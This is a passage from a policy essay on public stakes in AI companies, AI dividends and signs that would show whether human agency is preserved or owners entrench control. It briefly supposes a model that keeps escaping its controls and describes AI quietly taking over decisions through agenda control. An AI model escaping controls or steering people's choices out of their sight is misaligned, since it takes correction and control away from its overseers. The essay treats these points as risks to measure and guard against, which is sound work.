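Voters would have the same conflict of interest as officials. Suppose the commissioners want a long pause because a new model keeps escaping its controls, and investors expect the pause to reduce the companies' value by a third. While the fund pays $824 a year, each person loses about $275 a year, which most people would probably accept for the sake of safety. If it pays $30,000, each person loses $10,000, and a family of four loses $40,000. People who depended on the payments would have a strong financial motive to believe the model was safe.

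Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, fears that the government would want to keep the companies from ever failing. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue them, but Congress could use other money, and would be under pressure to do so if most voters lived on AI shares. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is true of the government's accounts, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but families that had come to rely on the payments could still lose income.

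OpenAI's fund would depend less on AI profits because it could invest in many industries, while Sanders's would hold only AI companies, excluding their other businesses. A fund could reduce this dependence further by investing abroad, as Norway's does, although under full automation almost every company's profits might depend on AI. An ordinary tax on AI profits creates the same dependence if it pays for most of people's income, so the objection doesn't apply only to share ownership. A government that also taxed land and consumption would still have other revenue during a pause.

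### People in other countries

Sanders justifies his bill by saying that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates must benefit humanity. But the bill would pay Americans. If the same $280 billion were split equally among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, each would get about $34 a year.

A nurse in Nairobi who lost her job to American software would get nothing from either fund and have no vote on who ran it. Growiec and colleagues argue that, for inequality in a country like hers, it makes no difference whether the profits go to foreign owners or to AI systems acting for themselves. Inequality there might even look modest, because hardly anyone in the country would own the machines, and its statistics would leave out the people abroad who received the enormous gains.

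Kenya's government could tax sales of AI software in the country, or ask for shares in the company that sells it. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal that would base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country, so that moving its headquarters would not reduce what it owes. The European Union could probably insist on something like this, since no AI company wants to lose such a large market. A small, poor country would have less bargaining power, because the company might leave. Norway bought its Nvidia shares with oil money, which few countries have.

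Growiec and colleagues think that most redistribution schemes would work better with international cooperation. But the countries with the most AI companies would gain the least from agreeing on common terms. Other governments can still offer them markets, minerals and military alliances in return. Full automation could make these offers less valuable, so a country that wants a share has good reason to ask for it now.

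### Computing power instead of money

The public could get access to AI instead of money. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a "Right to AI", which would give everyone affordable access and training in how to use it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI puts access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity. OpenAI sells AI, so it would benefit if governments paid for everyone to have it. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, is suspicious of the whole document, which appeared as the company faced growing competition and prepared for a stock market listing.

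The comparison with electricity suggests how access to AI could become an enforceable right. In many countries, customers can complain to a regulator if their electricity company overcharges them or cuts them off unfairly. If AI users had the same protection, a company could not take away someone's AI doctor and lawyer for criticising the company. The company would have less power over her, even if she owned none of its shares. OpenAI's list mentions cost and training, but not a right of appeal.

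On the *All-In* podcast in 2024, Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, sell or donate. Many people would sell their slices, and the scheme would become a basic income whose size depended on the price of computing. Banning sales would prevent this, but then people who were short of rent money couldn't raise it from their slices, even if they had more AI than they needed.

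The value of a slice would also depend on how the government defined it. A fixed number of tokens would lose value as AI got cheaper. In Growiec and colleagues' model, a fixed percentage of the country's chips would gain value as the economy grew, because physical machines become the bottleneck. But the chips would still sit in some company's data centre, and if they ran that company's model, the company could slow the service down or refuse certain requests.

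A public data centre running open-weight models would let people draft a contract or check a diagnosis without depending on OpenAI or Google for permission. California has begun planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Someone using a public data centre might still be at a disadvantage in a lawsuit against either company, because the company would have better models and much more computing power.

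## What the cases share and which signs would tell the outcomes apart

No country has yet given its people a stake in frontier AI on the scale that Sanders proposes, so nobody can observe whether such a stake would protect them. Past cases are the closest available evidence.

### Eight cases side by side

| Case | Did people get richer? | Were they needed? | Was their claim legally secure? | Could they remove those in charge? | What followed |
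|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British workers, 1780–1918 | Yes, after decades of slow pay growth | Yes | No | Not until they got the vote | Pay caught up, and later most adults could vote |
| Kuwaiti citizens | Yes | Only partly | No | No | Benefits continued, but the emir suspended parliament |
| Norwegians | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Parliament kept control of the oil fund |
| Alaskans | A little | Yes | No | Yes | Politicians cut the dividend and still had to face voters |
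| Americans in the $1,000-a-month trial | Yes, for three years | Yes, by employers | A charity's promise | Not at the charity | Some left jobs, but voting didn't change |
| Danish chatbot users | Hardly | Yes | No claim to the gains | In government, but not at work | Pay stayed flat |
| Pensioners in rich democracies | Yes | No | Only partly | Yes | Governments kept paying |
| Anthropic's ordinary shareholders | Too early to say | Yes, for their money | Yes | No | Founders and trustees kept control |

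People got richer in most of these cases, but the effects on their political power differed widely. Legal security doesn't explain the differences, because hardly anyone in the table had it. Norway's parliament could drop its spending rule in the next budget, and legislatures can cut pensions, yet the money has kept coming. Anthropic's shareholders do own their shares securely, but they have almost no say in how the company is run.

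Whether people could remove those in charge fits the results better. Norwegians, Alaskans and pensioners could, and they kept their influence over the money, though Alaskans got less of it than many wanted. British workers couldn't for most of the nineteenth century, but their employers needed them, and the workers eventually got higher pay and the vote. Kuwaitis had little economic leverage and no way to remove the emir, and they lost their parliament but kept their benefits.

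Kuwait provides evidence for both sides of the argument. Its closed parliament supports the worry that owners would entrench their control. But the ruling family has also paid generous benefits for decades to people whose work it could mostly do without, so generosity doesn't always stop when nobody can enforce it.

Pensioners are the only group in the table that kept its influence without being needed, but they are a minority of adults in countries that still need everyone else to work. Norwegians, Alaskans and Danes had both the vote and economic leverage, so no case shows whether the vote alone would be enough to keep influence. The eight cases were chosen because they are well documented, and they are too few to rule out luck.

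### What makes a sign informative

The past can't settle the question, so it helps to know which signs to look for. A sign is informative only if it is more likely under one outcome than under the other.

Suppose a voter thinks superintelligence is equally likely to preserve people's agency or entrench its owners' control. She estimates an 80 per cent chance that a court will force an AI company to withdraw a model within ten years if agency is being preserved, and a 40 per cent chance if control is being entrenched. Her second estimate allows for the fact that powerful companies sometimes lose in court even in countries where they usually win. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 50 preserve agency, and 40 of those include such a ruling. The other 50 entrench control, and 20 of those include one. If a court does make such a ruling, her confidence that agency is being preserved should therefore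 rise from 50 to 67 per cent, because 40 of the 60 futures with a ruling preserve it.

If the ten years pass without a ruling, 10 of the remaining futures preserve agency and 30 don't, so her confidence should fall to 25 per cent. In this example, the absence of a ruling is stronger evidence than a ruling would have been. People easily overlook such evidence because newspapers rarely report that a court hasn't ruled.

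Now suppose the economy doubles, which she had given a probability of 0.9 under either outcome. That leaves 45 futures on each side, so her confidence stays at 50 per cent.

A second sign as strong as the court ruling would raise her confidence from 67 to 80 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. Another ruling by the same judge, for example, would add much less. The probabilities are her opinions, and a neighbour might choose others. Writing them down beforehand still makes it harder for either of them to treat every piece of news as confirmation.

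Several of the figures that people quote most often about AI resemble the doubling economy:

- **Growth.** American productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Both sides expect growth, and disagree about who will control what it produces.
- **Cheap services.** A company that had to answer to the public might offer free medical advice, and so might one that wanted people to depend on it.
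- **User numbers.** ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues wrote their study. People would use an adviser that served them well and also one that flattered them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the same complaint about adoption figures in general. If everybody uses AI to write code, they may have handed over control or just got a better tool.
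- **The existence of a dividend.** Alaska's elected politicians pay one, and Kuwait's unelected rulers have given citizens cash as well. The terms of a dividend are much more informative than its existence.

### Attempts to measure a loss of influence

The Decoder's *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment* reported that Kulveit and colleagues called for measures of disempowerment in business, culture and politics. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say that no widely accepted measure exists yet, and propose three. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to look for decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. The three measures are how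 decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

On a planning committee of five officials who decide by majority, any three can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems replace two of the officials, there are still ten, but only one consists entirely of people. If AI replaces a third official, the three AI systems can outvote the two remaining people. Tracking only the size of the minimal coalitions would miss these changes, because it stays at three throughout.

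AI could also take over the committee's decisions without a vote. For example, an AI system might choose which three of forty possible hospital sites the officials see. Boudreaux, in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this agenda control and thinks it is the hardest form to notice because people never learn about the options the AI left out. Anyone applying these measures would need to count whoever writes the shortlist as part of the coalition.

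Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a few human owners as easily as a set of machines, so their method is better suited to studying entrenchment than measures of humanity's overall influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, expresses effective human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but doesn't specify how that influence is divided among people. A country might score close to 1 even if the founders of its AI company made every important decision, since humans would be in charge.

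Sharma and colleagues defined disempowerment more narrowly in their study of conversations with Claude. By their definition, a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his position and acts on his own values within it. The household with the 180,000-dollar dividend could also be empowered in this sense, even though it has no power over the directors.

*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, scored 27 countries on how well protected they are against AI weakening their democracy, using 29 indicators about AI and 88 others. Denmark scored highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. The top ten countries were all liberal democracies, partly because the index deliberately marks authoritarian states down.

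The ranking also depends on how Snell and colleagues combine five component scores. A country that scores 90 on four of them and 20 on the fifth has an ordinary average of 76, which ranks it above a country that scores 74 on all five. With a geometric average, which penalises weak spots, the first country scores 67 and falls below the second. New Zealand drops from 10th place to 19th when the researchers make this change. They call the index an early pilot.

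*The AI Power Disparity Index* is still a proposal. It would compare the power of groups such as AI companies, governments and the public, partly by what one group gives up to influence another and what the second would lose by refusing. By this standard, the household would lose 180,000 dollars a year by defying the directors, while the directors would lose almost nothing by cutting the household off. The proposal warns against reducing power to a single number or equating it with money.

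### Nine signs to watch

Since no single measure is good enough yet, it makes sense to follow several.

| Sign | Latest reading | Change that would worry |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 53.0% in the United States | A fall that continues for years |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from work | Roughly half in rich countries | A fall, with a few companies making up the difference |
| Steps needed to stop a public dividend | One annual budget in Alaska | A payment that one person can stop |
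| Fewest people who can choose most of the directors | 12 across five leading AI companies | Fewer people, or voting rules that never expire |
| Lag of open-weight models | About 3 months (late 2025) | A growing lag |
| Public decisions that overrode an AI company | Few, and mostly negotiated | Legal powers that governments never use |
| Acts of government and force that need human consent | No regular figures | Fewer such acts, or approval without scrutiny |
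| Public services that staff could run without AI | No regular figures | Staff who can no longer do the work |
| Democracy indices | 45 countries declining, 19 improving (2024) | Falling scores where AI pays for the state |

**Labour share.** The labour share in American businesses outside farming was at its lowest in the third quarter of 2026 since the series began in 1947, The Tribune reports. On a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of all income in the economy, and 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which they make up less than half, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

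The quarterly figures are too unreliable for small changes to mean much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the second-quarter share at 52.9 per cent, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). The bureau's own *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* later gave 52.8. The bureau must have raised that figure since, or 53.0 would not have been a record low. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* describes an earlier record low that the bureau also revised.

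AI may not have caused much of the fall, which began decades ago as unions weakened and manufacturing moved abroad. The labour share is also an imperfect measure of leverage. Under the production formula used earlier for machines and workers, if s is the labour share and σ the elasticity of substitution, a general strike would cost owners this fraction of their income:

1 − (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

With a labour share of 53 per cent, owners would lose 78 per cent of their income if all workers stopped working and the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines (σ) were 1.5, but only 31 per cent if σ were 3. So workers could lose more than half of their leverage if machines became better substitutes for them, even if the labour share didn't change.

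Labour's share of income is also likely to fall under both outcomes, because even if agency is preserved, people could live on dividends and control the companies through their votes. If the probability of a large fall is 70 per cent when agency is preserved and 90 per cent when control is entrenched, seeing one lowers confidence in preservation from 50 to 44 per cent.

**Taxes on work.** These taxes raise about half of government revenue in OECD countries, according to the rough estimate given earlier. That share could fall harmlessly if a government switched to taxing consumption, which still spreads the burden over millions of people. The share of revenue from the ten largest corporate taxpayers would be a useful second figure.

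Once a law establishes a dividend, it is easy to count the separate votes needed to stop it and to check whether recipients could sue. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend on his own in 2016, and the state's highest court allowed it. A dividend can look safer than it is if the law protects its size but not people's right to receive it, as happened with Kuwaitis who lost their citizenship. The steps needed to remove one person from the list are therefore worth counting too.

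**Votes in AI companies.** The count of twelve people applies Moon and Boudreaux's concept of minimal coalitions to company boards. That count could rise without making anyone safer, because ordinary shareholders might care less about safety than the founders do. Formal control can also fail in practice, as it did for OpenAI's board in 2023.

**Open-weight models.** If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, it matters less who controls the best one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. A year earlier, it had put the lag at about a year. A short lag could be falsely reassuring, because benchmark scores don't measure who can afford the chips to run a model for millions of people. Three months might also be a decisive lead if AI were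 improving itself quickly. A growing lag could have a good cause, such as a government blocking the public release of a model that can design weapons.

The nearest example so far of a government overriding an AI company is the influence of two state attorneys general on OpenAI's restructuring. The most useful thing to count would be decisions that a company publicly opposed and then obeyed. But a government can also override a company to gain power for itself. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the US defence department's dispute with Anthropic a warning shot. If the department had forced the company to allow mass surveillance, the count would have gone up while ordinary people lost power. Decisions should therefore count in the public's favour only if courts can review them and they leave people with something they can enforce.

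**Human consent.** A government could list acts that require several people's agreement, such as firing on a crowd, cutting off someone's benefits or detaining a suspect. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human role in areas such as military action and democratic government. Because approval can become a formality, RAND also suggests tracking how often people override AI, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

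A low override rate is ambiguous because the AI may be right. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing approvers by slipping in cases they should reject. An official who approves 17 out of 20 benefit refusals with obvious mistakes isn't much of a check. A commenter on the post adds that people may notice an error and still not act on it, because they fear liability or their office responds too slowly. The test should therefore measure whether someone stopped the decision.

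**Taking the work back.** People can reverse a bad decision to rely on AI only if somebody still knows how to do the job. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, proposes measuring how quickly people's skills decay and how dependent organisations become on particular tools. A tax office could run one district without AI for a week each year and record how much work got done. Poor results wouldn't always matter, since few people need to know how to process tax returns by hand if the office can switch to another supplier's AI.

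**Democracy indices.** *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* gives the 2024 figures in the table, which come from the research project V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy). It adds that 28 per cent of the world's population (2.3 billion people) lived in democracies that year, down from 52 per cent in 2016. Most of that drop reflects V-Dem's decision to stop counting India as a democracy. V-Dem's 2026 report found sharper declines across Western Europe, according to The Korea Times, though Denmark, Sweden and Norway still ranked highest.

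The indices were not designed to detect the kind of loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. International IDEA (2026), an organisation that supports democracy, assesses 174 countries using 155 indicators, some based on expert surveys. Experts can judge whether an election was fair more easily than whether the winners understand the laws they pass. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical world around 2049 where elections still take place and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. A country like that could keep a high score for years, so a falling score should worry us more than a steady one should reassure us.

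### Which signs would come early enough

Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that people should act while rulers still have something to fear from them, so a sign that appears only after people have lost that leverage is of limited use. A falling labour share may be such a sign. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were 3, a general strike would cost owners only 16 per cent of their income by the time the labour share had fallen to 30 per cent. Revenue from taxes on work would fall at about the same time, since it depends on the same wages.

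Democracy indices are also slow. Most come out once a year, and Snell and colleagues object that existing indices record only threats that have already materialised. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes a faster source, which reports events in 173 countries every month and rates their effect on democracy on a five-point scale. A decree that takes the vote away from naturalised citizens could appear there long before it affected a yearly score.

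The earliest signs are in rules that people write before anyone depends on them. Anthropic and SpaceX fixed their voting arrangements before they listed in 2026, and both arrangements could last for decades. OpenAI hasn't listed yet, so regulators and investors can still ask for different terms. Legislators can make a dividend hard to repeal when they draft it, which is much easier than persuading a later government to give up the power to cut it. A defence ministry can decide how many people must approve a drone strike before it buys the drones.

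Early signs are less reliable because companies and governments can change or ignore the rules. Tests with planted errors help because an agency can run them within months of introducing an AI system and repeat them every year. How far open-weight models lag is also quick to measure, but harder to interpret.

### Two countries with the same growth

Calden and Merrow are invented countries that adopted the same AI systems ten years ago. Both economies have since grown by 10 per cent a year and are now 2.6 times as large.

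| | Calden | Merrow |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend per adult | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Adults who use an AI assistant | 90% | 90% |
| Labour share | Down from 55% to 35% | Down from 55% to 35% |
| Democracy score out of 100 | 84 | 84 |
| What it takes to stop the dividend | A minister's signature | Votes in two successive parliaments |
| Has a court overruled the main AI company? | Never | Yes, over its refusal to serve a critic |
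| Planted errors that officials stop | 15% | 70% |

Neither living standards nor democracy scores would distinguish the two countries, and the fall in the labour share is equally worrying in both.

To use the last three rows, the visitor has to estimate how likely each sign is under each outcome. Suppose a dividend that is hard to stop has a probability of 0.6 if agency is being preserved and 0.3 if control is being entrenched. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 for a court overruling the company, and 0.6 and 0.2 for officials stopping most planted errors. Merrow has all three signs, so multiplying the ratios turns even odds into 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 to 1 in favour of preserved agency, or 92 per cent. Calden has none of the signs, and the same method gives a 9 per cent probability of preserved agency.

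Those figures overstate the certainty, because the signs aren't really independent. A country with a strong parliament probably also has courts that are willing to rule against companies. If the visitor leaves the dividend out for that reason, the figures become 86 per cent for Merrow and 14 per cent for Calden. The court case could also be misleading if the company lost it on purpose to look accountable and the loss did it no harm.

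Calden's people may not have lost their power yet. They still hold elections, and work brings in a third of the country's income. A new parliament could copy Merrow's dividend law within a few months and ask the AI company to accept it while the company still needs Calden's engineers and electricians. After another ten years, the company might need neither, and its taxes might fund most of the government's budget.
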